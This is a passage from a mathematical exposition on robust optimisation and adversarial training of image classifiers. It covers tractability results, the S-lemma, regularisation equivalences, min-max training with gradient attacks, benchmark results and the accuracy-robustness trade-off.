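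A convex function on a box attains its maximum at a corner, so we can take every $\zeta_i$ to be 1 or −1. Each choice divides the triangle's three vertices into two groups, and the quadratic form equals 4 times the number of sides that run between the groups. At most two of the three sides can run between them, so the maximum is 8. For a larger graph, maximising the corresponding quadratic form means dividing the vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. This is the maximum cut problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

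This constraint is hard even though extra variables turn an $\ell^1$ norm into linear constraints and uncertain linear problems are tractable. The linear version requires $-y_i\le(Px-p)_i\le y_i$, with the $y_i$ adding up to at most 1. Its robust counterpart is tractable, but it is a different, more cautious problem, because it fixes each $y_i$ before the data are known and each $y_i$ must therefore cover its own worst case. In the triangle example, every coordinate of $B\zeta$ can reach 4, so the $y_i$ add up to 12, although the true worst case is 8.

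### Concave is easy, convex is usually hard

These examples suggest that the worst case over a convex, tractable uncertainty set is easy to find when the constraint function is linear or concave in the perturbation, and generally hard to find otherwise. On a convex set, every local maximum of a concave function is a global one, so an algorithm that keeps improving its solution cannot get stuck at a poor one. A convex function may have a local maximum at each of exponentially many corners of the set.

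For the full robust problem to be convex, the function should also be convex in the decision $x$. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so the minimisation over $x$ then has no poor local minima either.

According to *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026), the inner maximum has an explicit solution when the function is linear in the data and the data range over a box or an ellipsoid, but not in most other cases. When there is no explicit solution, the maximum may still be easy to compute numerically if the function is concave.

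The rule has exceptions among the problems it classes as hard. A convex function is easy to maximise over a set with few corners, because an algorithm can check every corner. In $L$ dimensions, the $\ell^1$ ball has only $2L$ corners, compared with $2^L$ for the box. A convex quadratic function is also easy to maximise over a single ellipsoid, for a reason explained below. The output of a neural network is usually neither convex nor concave in its input, and the hardness results for robust networks stem from this.

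### Safe approximations and the S-lemma

When the exact worst case is out of reach, a provable upper bound may be good enough. In the triangle example, the quadratic form can be rewritten as

$$\zeta^\top B\zeta=3(\zeta_1^2+\zeta_2^2+\zeta_3^2)-(\zeta_1+\zeta_2+\zeta_3)^2.$$

The last term only subtracts, and each $\zeta_i^2$ is at most 1, so the maximum is at most 9. The true maximum is 8, and the linear version gave 12.

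The same idea works for any form over the box. Look for multipliers $\lambda_i\ge0$ such that $\sum_i\lambda_i\zeta_i^2-\zeta^\top B\zeta$ is never negative. The worst case is then at most $\sum_i\lambda_i$, and finding the smallest such sum is a semidefinite problem. By a theorem of Yurii Nesterov, the resulting bound exceeds the true maximum by at most a factor of $\pi/2\approx1.57$ when $B$ has no negative eigenvalues. (Duality gives related bounds for neural networks.)

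In *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski define a safe approximation as a tractable constraint that admits only robust feasible solutions. It may reject some robust solutions, but the tightness factor $\vartheta$ limits how conservative it is. Any solution it rejects is not robust when the errors can be slightly more than $\vartheta$ times as large.

Suppose the triangle constraint requires $\|B\zeta\|_1$ to be at most 72, and the errors range between $-\rho$ and $\rho$. The true worst case is $8\rho$, so the constraint holds up to $\rho=9$. The semidefinite bound of $9\rho$ proves this only up to $\rho=8$, and the cruder bound of $12\rho$ only up to $\rho=6$.

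In their 2002 survey, Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that an approximation within a modest constant factor is acceptable because analysts usually know the size of the errors only roughly. This seems right for most engineering data. It is less convincing when a requirement fixes the size of the perturbation, because a design that meets it may then fail the approximate test.

The S-lemma shows when the multiplier method loses nothing. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be quadratic functions, with $q_1(\zeta)>0$ for at least one $\zeta$. Then $q_0(\zeta)\ge0$ holds wherever $q_1(\zeta)\ge0$ if and only if there is a number $\lambda\ge0$ such that

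$$q_0(\zeta)-\lambda q_1(\zeta)\ge0\quad\text{for all }\zeta.$$

One direction is obvious, since a suitable $\lambda$ proves the claim. Surprisingly, such a $\lambda$ always exists when the claim is true, even if the functions are not convex. If $q_1\ge0$ describes an ellipsoid, the lemma replaces the worst-case constraint over the ellipsoid with one semidefinite constraint and one extra variable.

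For example, suppose we replace the triangle's box with the ball $\zeta_1^2+\zeta_2^2+\zeta_3^2\le3$, which contains it. The maximum of the form is then exactly 9, attained at about $(1.22,-1.22,0)$, and the multiplier 3 proves that the form cannot exceed 9. The box needs three conditions, $\zeta_i^2\le1$. With several conditions, suitable multipliers still prove an upper bound, but the best bound they can prove may be larger than the true maximum.

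### Conic quadratic and semidefinite problems

An uncertain conic quadratic constraint has the form $\|A x+b\|_2\le t$, where $A$ and $b$ depend linearly on the errors. Squaring the left-hand side gives a convex quadratic function of the errors, so the S-lemma handles the constraint exactly when the errors lie in a single ellipsoid. A box raises the same difficulty as in the triangle example. Semidefinite problems can be NP-hard even when the errors lie in an ellipsoid.

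The table below combines the results in the surveys by Ben-Tal and colleagues and by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski. "NP-hard" refers to the general case, and a factor of 1 means the reformulation is exact.

| Uncertain problem | Uncertainty set | Exact solution | Proven tightness factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either type | Convex hull of a short list of scenarios | Tractable | 1 |
| Conic quadratic | One ellipsoid | Tractable | 1 |
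| Conic quadratic | Box | NP-hard | At most $\pi/2$ |
| Conic quadratic | Intersection of ellipsoids with the same centre | NP-hard | At most $\sqrt{2\ln(6R)}$ |
| Semidefinite | One error matrix of bounded norm | Tractable | 1 |
| Semidefinite | Ellipsoid of possible loads on a truss | Tractable | 1 |
| Semidefinite | Box, where each error changes the matrix by one of rank at most $\mu$ | NP-hard | At most $\pi/2$ for $\mu\le2$, at most $\pi\sqrt{\mu}/2$ for $\mu\ge3$ |
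| Semidefinite | Ball | NP-hard | At most the smaller of $\sqrt{M}$ and $\sqrt{L}$ |

Here $R$ is the sum of the ranks of the matrices that describe the ellipsoids, $M$ is the size of the uncertain matrix and $L$ is the number of errors. The conic quadratic factors apply when the errors on the two sides of the constraint are separate. If a single ellipsoid links both sides, the problem remains tractable, but Ben-Tal and Nemirovski knew of no semidefinite form for it.

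Most of these factors are small. The one for intersected ellipsoids stays below 6.1 even when $R$ is 15 million. The factor for semidefinite problems over a ball is much weaker because it can grow with the square root of the problem's size. For the box, the formulas in the table come from a more precise function of the rank, and *Dilations, Linear Matrix Inequalities, the Matrix Cube Problem and Beta Distributions* (2014) proves that this function is the best possible for this approximation.

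A safe approximation can work very well in practice. Ben-Tal and colleagues return to the antenna with 40 rings, now measuring the root-mean-square distance between its response and the ideal one. The nominal design has a distance of 0.014 with exact weights, between 0.17 and 0.89 when the weights are off by up to 0.1%, and between 2.9 and 19.6 when they are off by up to 2%. The design from the safe approximation for a box has a distance of about 0.025 in all three cases.

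The NP-hard entries in the table cannot become tractable unless P equals NP, so later work has mostly added special cases and wider families of sets:

- *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) gives exact semidefinite forms for conic quadratic problems in which linear constraints cut off part of a matrix-norm ball, under suitable conditions.
- *Tight Computationally Efficient Approximation of Matrix Norms with Applications* (2021) extends the tight bounds for uncertain matrices to ellitopes, a family of sets that includes intersections of ellipsoids with the same centre.
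- *First-order SDSOS-convex semi-algebraic optimization and exact SOCP relaxations* (2025) finds an exact conic quadratic form for a class of robust problems with convex polynomial constraints. Both the polynomials and the uncertainty set need a special structure.

The 2025 result adds a tractable row for those polynomial problems but leaves the existing rows unchanged. The 2026 classification by Poss and colleagues shows that even a linear problem with a polyhedral uncertainty set becomes ∃ℝ-complete if the set depends on the decision, for instance because the company can pay for better measurements. Such a problem is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

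### Decisions that can wait for the data

Making some decisions after the data are known gives less cautious plans, but these are usually harder to compute. An adjustable decision is a function of the errors, and a computer cannot store a general function of many variables. Poss and colleagues show that the two-stage problem is coNP-complete even when all constraints are linear and all variables continuous. The standard remedy is an affine decision rule, $y(\zeta)=\eta_0+\eta^\top\zeta$, which leaves only the coefficients $\eta_0$ and $\eta$ to choose. If the coefficients that multiply the adjustable decisions in the constraints are exact, the constraints stay linear in $\zeta$, and the derivations for boxes, balls and polyhedra still apply. If they are uncertain, the constraints become quadratic in $\zeta$. The S-lemma then gives an exact answer for one ellipsoid, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski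 report a safe approximation for intersections of $k$ ellipsoids, with a factor that grows like $\ln(k+1)$. In the earlier example of two warehouses whose demands add up to at most 1, the affine rule "stock exactly the local demand" needs only 1 unit in total, compared with 2 for a fixed plan. Affine rules do not help in the triangle example, where letting the auxiliary variables $y_i$ follow them still gives 12, because the box is symmetric and the rule has to work for both $\zeta$ and $-\zeta$. *Soft Separation for Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2026) avoids such restrictions and gives algorithms for the general adjustable problem. They come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after a number of iterations polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, although this does not by itself limit the work in each iteration.

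## How does training a network become a robust problem?

Training becomes a robust problem when we treat the training inputs as uncertain data and the weights as the decision variables. The worst case then has a simple formula for a linear classifier, but usually not for a network with hidden layers. Training such a network therefore involves searching for bad perturbations, and the search may not come close to the worst one.

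### A linear classifier

A linear classifier answers with the sign of $w^\top x+b$. If the correct class $y$ is either 1 or −1, the margin $y(w^\top x+b)$ is positive exactly when the answer is right. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,w^\top\delta$, so the smallest margin within distance $\epsilon$ is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\big(w^\top(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w^\top x+b)-\epsilon\|w\|_*,\qquad \|w\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1}w^\top\delta.$$

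The dual norm of the weights, $\|w\|_*$, is the $\ell^1$ norm for $\ell^\infty$ perturbations and the $\ell^2$ norm for $\ell^2$ perturbations, as with box and ball uncertainty in a linear constraint.

Rule A classifies a point by the sign of $x_1$, and rule B by the sign of $0.1x_1+0.9x_2$. Both have weights with $\ell^1$ norm 1. At the point (0.5, 0), A's margin is 0.5 and B's is 0.05, so an $\ell^\infty$ change just above 0.5 can flip A's answer and one just above 0.05 can flip B's. Multiplying B's weights by ten would raise its margin to 0.5, but it would also raise the norm to 10, and a change just above 0.05 could still flip the answer. Robustness at a point therefore depends on the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, which here is the $\ell^1$ norm.

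In high dimension, the choice of norm matters much more. Take an image with 10,000 pixels between 0 and 1, and a classifier whose weights are all 0.01 or −0.01. The weights have $\ell^2$ norm 1 and $\ell^1$ norm 100. If the margin is 0.5, an $\ell^2$ perturbation needs a length of 0.5 to remove it, but an $\ell^\infty$ perturbation needs only 0.005 per pixel, little more than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that neural networks are similarly vulnerable because they behave too linearly.

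The formula also makes robust training of a linear classifier tractable. If the loss is convex and non-increasing in the margin, subtracting $\epsilon\|w\|_*$ from every margin leaves the problem convex in $w$ and $b$. However, the resulting classifier is useless if $\epsilon$ is too large. Suppose the data are one "plus" point at $x_1=0.5$ and one "minus" point at $x_1=-0.5$, and $\epsilon=0.6$. The worst-case margins then average at most zero for any weights. With the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-\text{margin})$, zero weights are optimal, which gives a constant classifier like rule C.

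### Robustness as regularisation

Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the size of the weights. Statisticians use it to stop a model from fitting the noise in its training examples. In linear regression, ridge (or Tikhonov) regularisation penalises the $\ell^2$ norm of the weights. The lasso penalises the $\ell^1$ norm and tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

Both penalties come out of robust optimisation. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the training inputs and let $y$ list the correct answers. Robust regression solves

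$$\min_w\max_{\Delta\in U}\|y-(X+\Delta)w\|_2.$$

El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, allowed bounded errors in both $X$ and $y$. They solved the problem using conic quadratic optimisation and interpreted the result as Tikhonov regularisation with a principled choice of the penalty's strength. When only $X$ is uncertain and the squares of all the errors add up to at most $\rho^2$, the worst-case residual norm is exactly $\|y-Xw\|_2+\rho\|w\|_2$.

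Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, instead bounded the errors in each column of $X$, which holds all the recorded values of one feature. If each column's error has $\ell^2$ norm at most $c$, the worst case is

$$\|y-Xw\|_2+c\|w\|_1.$$

By the triangle inequality, the error in column $j$ can lengthen the residual $y-Xw$ by at most $c|w_j|$. All the columns can reach this limit together, because each error can point along the residual, with its sign chosen to lengthen it. For example, if the residual has length 5 and the weights are $(2,-1)$, errors of up to 0.1 in each column give a worst-case length of 5.3, while an error of up to 0.1 in the whole matrix gives about 5.22.

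Ridge and lasso usually square the residual, which changes the penalty strength that corresponds to a given error size. Xu and colleagues note that the solutions are otherwise the same. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) similarly derives the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, from errors in individual features together with errors in the matrix as a whole.

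The lasso solves a problem that is robust to errors in $X$, but it is still sensitive to its training data in another way. Xu and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that favours sparse weights, such as the lasso, cannot be stable in the sense used in learning theory, where deleting one training example should barely change the result.

For classification, the best-known link concerns the support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises the sum of the hinge losses plus a penalty on $w$. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008), Xu, Caramanis and Mannor let the training inputs move by a total distance of at most $c$, shared among all $m$ examples. Provided that no linear classifier gets every training example right, they prove that

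$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_{i=1}^m\max\big(0,1-y_i(w^\top(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big)=c\|w\|_*+\sum_{i=1}^m\max\big(0,1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\big).$$

Moving an example by a distance $r$ adds at most $r\|w\|_*$ to its hinge loss, and exactly that much if its margin is below 1. The condition on the data ensures that such an example always exists, so the worst case can move that example by the full amount allowed. Without the condition, the worst-case and regularised losses can differ. For example, if every margin is 3 and $c\|w\|_*=1$, the worst-case loss is still 0, but the regularised loss is 1.

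| Model | What may change | Effect on the training loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | The whole matrix, by at most $\rho$ | Adds $\rho\|w\|_2$ |
| Linear regression | Each column, by at most $c$ | Adds $c\|w\|_1$ |
| Support vector machine | All the inputs, by a total of at most $c$ | Adds $c\|w\|_*$ |
| Linear classifier | Each input, by at most $\epsilon$ | Subtracts $\epsilon\|w\|_*$ from every margin |

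Xu and colleagues prefer a shared budget because letting each of the $m$ examples move by $c$ would permit a total movement of $mc$, which they consider far too cautious for random noise. A shared budget is sensible for noisy training data, but a stable network has to withstand a perturbation at every data point. With 1,000 examples and a shared budget of 1, the average movement is at most 0.001. An ordinary support vector machine therefore solves a robust problem that does not describe a stable classifier.

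Robust regression is also close to regularisation when each example has its own perturbation budget. The worst squared error at example $i$ is $(|y_i-w^\top x_i|+\epsilon\|w\|_*)^2$. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) finds that training against $\ell^\infty$ perturbations gives sparse weights and is equivalent to the lasso, though no explicit formula converts between the perturbation size and the lasso's regularisation strength. Training against $\ell^2$ perturbations resembles ridge regression, except when the perturbations are large.

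### The min-max problem for a deep network

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, carried the per-example version over to neural networks. They started from robust optimisation, gave each training input $x_i$ an uncertainty set $U_i$, such as a ball around it, and proposed to solve

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i=1}^m\;\max_{\tilde x_i\in U_i}L(\theta,\tilde x_i,y_i),$$

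where $\theta$ contains all the weights and $L$ is the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the same problem for the distribution $D$ that the examples come from:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Since nobody knows $D$ exactly, training uses the average over a finite set of examples. Solving the min-max problem protects the trained network against changes to its input, but the network remains sensitive to its training data.

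Mądry and colleagues valued this formulation because it gives a guarantee. The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If this loss stays below 0.69 for every allowed perturbation, the correct class always has a probability above one half, so no allowed perturbation can change the answer. But proving this requires the true maximum of the loss, or at least an upper bound on it. A search gives only a lower bound, so even if it finds no perturbation that changes the answer, it doesn't prove that none exists.

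The choice of loss causes a further problem when there are more than two classes. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that replacing the classification error with a smooth loss weakens the min-max formulation. Suppose one perturbation leads to probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, with the correct class first, and another leads to 0.45, 0.55 and 0. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first, because its cross-entropy is higher (1.08 against 0.80), even though only the second makes the network answer wrongly.

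### Which conditions for tractability fail

A robust problem is usually tractable if its objective is convex in the decision and concave in the perturbation, but the objective for training a deep network generally satisfies neither condition.

Even a network with one hidden unit can have a loss that is not convex in the weights. Let the output be $a\,\rho(wx)$, where $\rho$ is the ReLU, and suppose it should equal 1 at $x=1$. The weights $(a,w)=(4,0.25)$ and $(0.25,4)$ both fit perfectly, so a convex loss would also be zero at their average, $(2.125,2.125)$. But the output there is about 4.52, which gives a squared error of about 12.4.

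To see how concavity in the perturbation fails, consider a single input that may move by up to 1 in either direction, and suppose the loss is

$$f(\delta)=\max(1+0.1\delta,\;0.5-\delta).$$

ReLU networks can produce functions that are not concave in the perturbation $\delta$. Here $f(-1)=1.5$ and $f(1)=1.1$, so a concave function would be at least 1.3 at $\delta=0$, but $f(0)=1$. In one dimension an algorithm can check both ends, but the box of perturbations for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $2^{3072}$ corners, and for a general network the worst perturbation need not lie at a corner.

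Linear classifiers with hinge loss also violate the concavity condition, since the hinge loss is convex in the perturbation. They remain tractable because the perturbation affects the loss only through the single number $w^\top\delta$, which is not the case for networks with hidden layers.

### One-step and multi-step search

For each small batch of examples, adversarial training searches for a perturbation of each example that makes the loss large, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed examples.

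The cheapest search replaces the loss by its linear approximation around $x$. The worst case of a linear function over an $\ell^\infty$ ball is easy to find, and the result is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

This method finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier with the usual losses, but it fails for the function $f$ above. The slope at $\delta=0$ is positive, so the method moves to $\delta=1$ and finds a loss of 1.1, although the maximum is 1.5.

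Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_xL(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed input if it has left the ball. Taking repeated steps helps when the gradient changes direction along the way. It does not help with $f$ if the search starts at 0, because the slope stays positive all the way to 1. Starting from a random point does help, because 27% of random starts fall below about −0.45 and lead to the true maximum.

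Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each of several test images, they ran the search from 100,000 random starting points. The local maxima were far apart, but their loss values were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers concluded that the inner problem was "tractable after all", at least for methods that use gradients.

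That is good evidence that further searches of the same kind would find little more. They acknowledge that it does not rule out a rare, much worse perturbation. They also use "tractable" to mean something weaker than that an algorithm provably gets close to the maximum in polynomial time.

A network trained with a weak search for harmful perturbations can fail completely against a stronger search. Mądry and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network against one-step perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. It classified 95.1% of test images correctly under the one-step attack but 0.0% under a multi-step attack of the same size, because it had learned to withstand only a narrow set of perturbations. The same architecture trained with a seven-step search classified 56.1% correctly under the one-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

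### What Danskin's theorem guarantees

Even after a search finds the worst perturbation exactly, we still need to determine how to change the weights. The worst perturbation depends on the weights, but Danskin's theorem shows when the gradient of the robust loss can be computed without accounting for that dependence.

Let $g(\theta,\delta)$ be the loss at one example and let $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}g(\theta,\delta)$. The theorem requires a compact set $S$, such as a closed ball, and a gradient $\nabla_\theta g$ that exists everywhere and is continuous in both arguments. The rate at which $\phi$ changes in a direction $h$ is then

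$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta^*}\;h^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*),$$

where $\delta^*$ ranges over all the worst perturbations. If there is only one, the gradient of $\phi$ is simply $\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$. Training can then treat the perturbed input as an ordinary example and take a normal gradient step.

In practice, the conditions rarely hold in full. ReLU networks are not differentiable at some points, though Mądry and colleagues reasonably expect training to avoid those points. The search also returns only an approximate maximiser. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a suboptimal perturbation can give a useless direction, or even a zero gradient that stops training.

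Ties cause trouble even if the search is perfect. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that the gradient at any worst perturbation, if it is not zero, gives a direction that reduces the robust loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, found a counterexample. A simple case shows the mistake. Suppose there are two weights and two perturbations, which give the losses

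$$g_1=1+2\theta_1+\theta_2,\qquad g_2=1-\theta_1+\theta_2.$$

At $\theta=(0,0)$ both losses equal 1. A step of size $t$ against the gradient of $g_1$ leads to $(-2t,-t)$, where $g_2=1+t$. A step against the gradient of $g_2$ leads to $(t,-t)$, where $g_1=1+t$. Either step raises the worst-case loss, however small $t$ is. Lowering $\theta_2$ alone would reduce both losses.

The corollary fails because it uses only the perturbation that supplied the gradient, whereas the theorem takes the maximum over all tied perturbations. Minimising a maximum tends to push the largest losses towards each other, although exact ties may be rare at randomly chosen weights. Latorre and colleagues propose a corrected direction that made CIFAR-10 networks robust faster early in training. Standard adversarial training still did better on ReLU networks with batch normalisation, which rescales layer outputs, and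 the researchers say that current theory cannot explain this.

Convergence is uncertain for related reasons. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that training may never converge if it alternates between finding the optimal classifier for the current perturbations and the optimal perturbations for the current classifier. This can happen even for a linear classifier in a simple statistical model where a robust equilibrium exists. Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, prove convergence for one form of adversarial training, but only for smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and for a loss that is strongly concave in the perturbation. Their result bounds only the average squared gradient of the robust loss. The bound includes an error from the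 imperfect search for perturbations, and a small gradient does not imply an approximate minimiser.

### Early results

Shaham and colleagues used one search step per update, which roughly doubled the training time. On MNIST, their best network raised accuracy on unperturbed test images from 99.09% to 99.33%. It also correctly classified 80% of 1,203 adversarial examples that the original network had misclassified. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 90.79% to 91.36%, and the new network correctly classified 65% of 1,712 adversarial examples.

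These tests were too easy. The adversarial examples in both collections targeted the original network, and the attacks on the new networks used only one step. Mądry and colleagues point out that the paper reports 70% accuracy for perturbations of up to 0.7 per pixel, although an attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

Their own tests were much stronger. On MNIST, their network was 98.8% accurate on unperturbed images and 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack they tried, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3. An ordinarily trained network of the same design was 99.2% accurate on unperturbed images but only 6.4% accurate under a one-step attack with the same limit. On CIFAR-10, their larger network was 87.3% accurate on unperturbed images and 45.8% accurate on perturbed ones, compared with 95.2% and 3.5% for the same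 network after ordinary training.

Training for this robustness took a lot of computation. Each search step needs a backward pass through the network, so a $k$-step search requires about $k+1$ backward passes per update instead of one, or roughly 8 for their CIFAR-10 network and 41 for MNIST. The method that Seidman and colleagues analyse reduces the computation by recomputing only the first layer's gradient in most search steps. Their analysis and experiments suggest that too many of these partial steps can make the result worse.

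### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table lists the most robust model for each benchmark. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed images.

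| Benchmark | Norm and radius | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average cost, same architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell^\infty$, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell^2$, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell^\infty$, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | $\ell^\infty$, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

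The last column is the average loss of clean accuracy across all the robust models for which Bunzel found an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture. It shows the effect of robust training on clean accuracy better than the gap to the best ordinary model, which may have a different design and much more training data.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from about 46% to 75% since 2017, even though the attacks used to test it are now stronger. That is substantial progress, but perturbations most people would barely notice still defeat the best model on a quarter of the images. These figures are upper bounds, because AutoAttack may miss some harmful perturbations. It probably misses few that other searches would find, since in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) a different attack, BETA, performed about as well on the leading models.

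The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the records were about two years old by July 2026. All four leaders use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead lists an adversarially trained network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10, probably because the paper used an earlier version of the ranking. RobustBench does not rank models by the compute used to train them.

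Longer adversarial training does not always help. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a network trained with ten-step search. Its robust accuracy on test images jumped after the first cut in the step size, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then fell as training continued. This is called robust overfitting. A lower robust loss on the training examples can come with less robustness on new ones.

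### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Shaham and colleagues found that robust training slightly improved clean accuracy, which they attributed to regularisation. Mądry and colleagues found that it lowered clean accuracy by about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Their stronger search probably explains much of the difference.

The leaderboard supports the view that robust models are less accurate on clean data in practice. Among the 90 robust models with an exact architectural match, Bunzel found only one that was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, by 0.39 points. But the gap has narrowed. The average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, and one CIFAR-10 model came within 4.3 points of the best ordinary model by combining a robust classifier with a non-robust one.

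Bunzel also reports a larger average drop in accuracy of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, an average that includes approximate architectural matches. That number seems too high because, for the leading model, the comparison uses a baseline of 95.34%, which is the substitute architecture's accuracy on the easier CIFAR-10.

Whether robustness must reduce accuracy depends on the data. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues argued that the trade-off can be inherent, as an example similar to theirs shows. Suppose the correct class is 1 or −1. One input, also 1 or −1, matches it 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weaker inputs equals 0.03 times the correct class plus random noise with standard deviation 1. A classifier that adds up the weaker inputs is right 99.9% of the time, because their sum averages 300 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 100. An attack that shifts each weaker input by 0.06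 towards the wrong class reverses that average and reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first input is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No classifier combines the advantages of both. After the shift, the weak inputs look exactly like those of the opposite class, so only the strong input can distinguish the two classes. A short calculation shows that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy here.

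This is consistent with the proof that a stable, accurate network exists for any finite set of consistently labelled points. Two random points in the example typically differ by more than 5 in at least one input, so some network is perfect and stable on any realistic training set, but it cannot be equally good on new points. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues study such conflicts in more detail in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, which gives exact formulas for adversarially trained linear classifiers when the numbers of inputs and examples grow in proportion.

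Photographs may not resemble this example. People easily recognise slightly perturbed images, which suggests that a classifier could be both more accurate and more robust than current ones. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a better definition of robustness could reconcile the two goals. The measured gaps cannot prove that the goals conflict, because they could also come from too little data, imperfect searches or networks that are too small. Bastounis and colleagues argue that, for some problems, adversarial training cannot help while the architecture stays fixed.

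## Why does ordinary training find non-robust networks?

Ordinary training often finds a network that is accurate but fragile, even when another network with the same architecture is both accurate and stable. Many settings of the weights fit the training examples equally well, so the result depends on the algorithm as well as the loss. Researchers call an algorithm's tendency to favour some of these settings over others its implicit bias, because the loss does not specify it.

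For a linear classifier, this bias can favour stability. Rules A and B fit the data equally well, but gradient descent moves towards A, the stable one. Because $x_2$ is zero at every data point, its weight does not affect the loss. Training therefore leaves that weight unchanged while the weight on $x_1$ keeps growing. With a hidden layer, the bias can instead favour an unstable rule.

### Which weights does gradient descent favour?

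The proofs use the exponential loss, $e^{-q}$, or the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-q})$, where $q=y\,\phi(x)$ is the margin of an example. Both keep falling as the margin grows, so the loss approaches zero while the weights grow without limit. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no constant in the output layer, doubling every weight multiplies the output by four but doesn't change the network's answers, so only the direction of the weight vector $\theta$, meaning the relative sizes of the weights, affects its answers.

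Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li (2019) and Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky (2020) worked out which directions are possible under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is on the correct side, the weights converge in direction to a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the problem

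$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\phi_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\;\text{ for every } i.$$

The KKT conditions hold at a minimum, but they can also hold elsewhere. Here they require

$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\phi_\theta(x_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,$$

with $\lambda_i=0$ for every example whose margin is above 1.

For a linear classifier, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest data point. This no longer holds for a network with a hidden layer. Most neurons may be inactive near a given data point, so the total size of the weights is a poor guide to how quickly the output changes there.

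### Nearly perpendicular data points

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that this bias can lead to fragile networks. The data set has $m$ points with $d$ coordinates, all at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. Each class contains at least a fixed share of the points. Different points are nearly perpendicular, and $m$ is at most $(d+1)/(3(p+1))$, where $p$ is the largest absolute value of the inner product between two different points.

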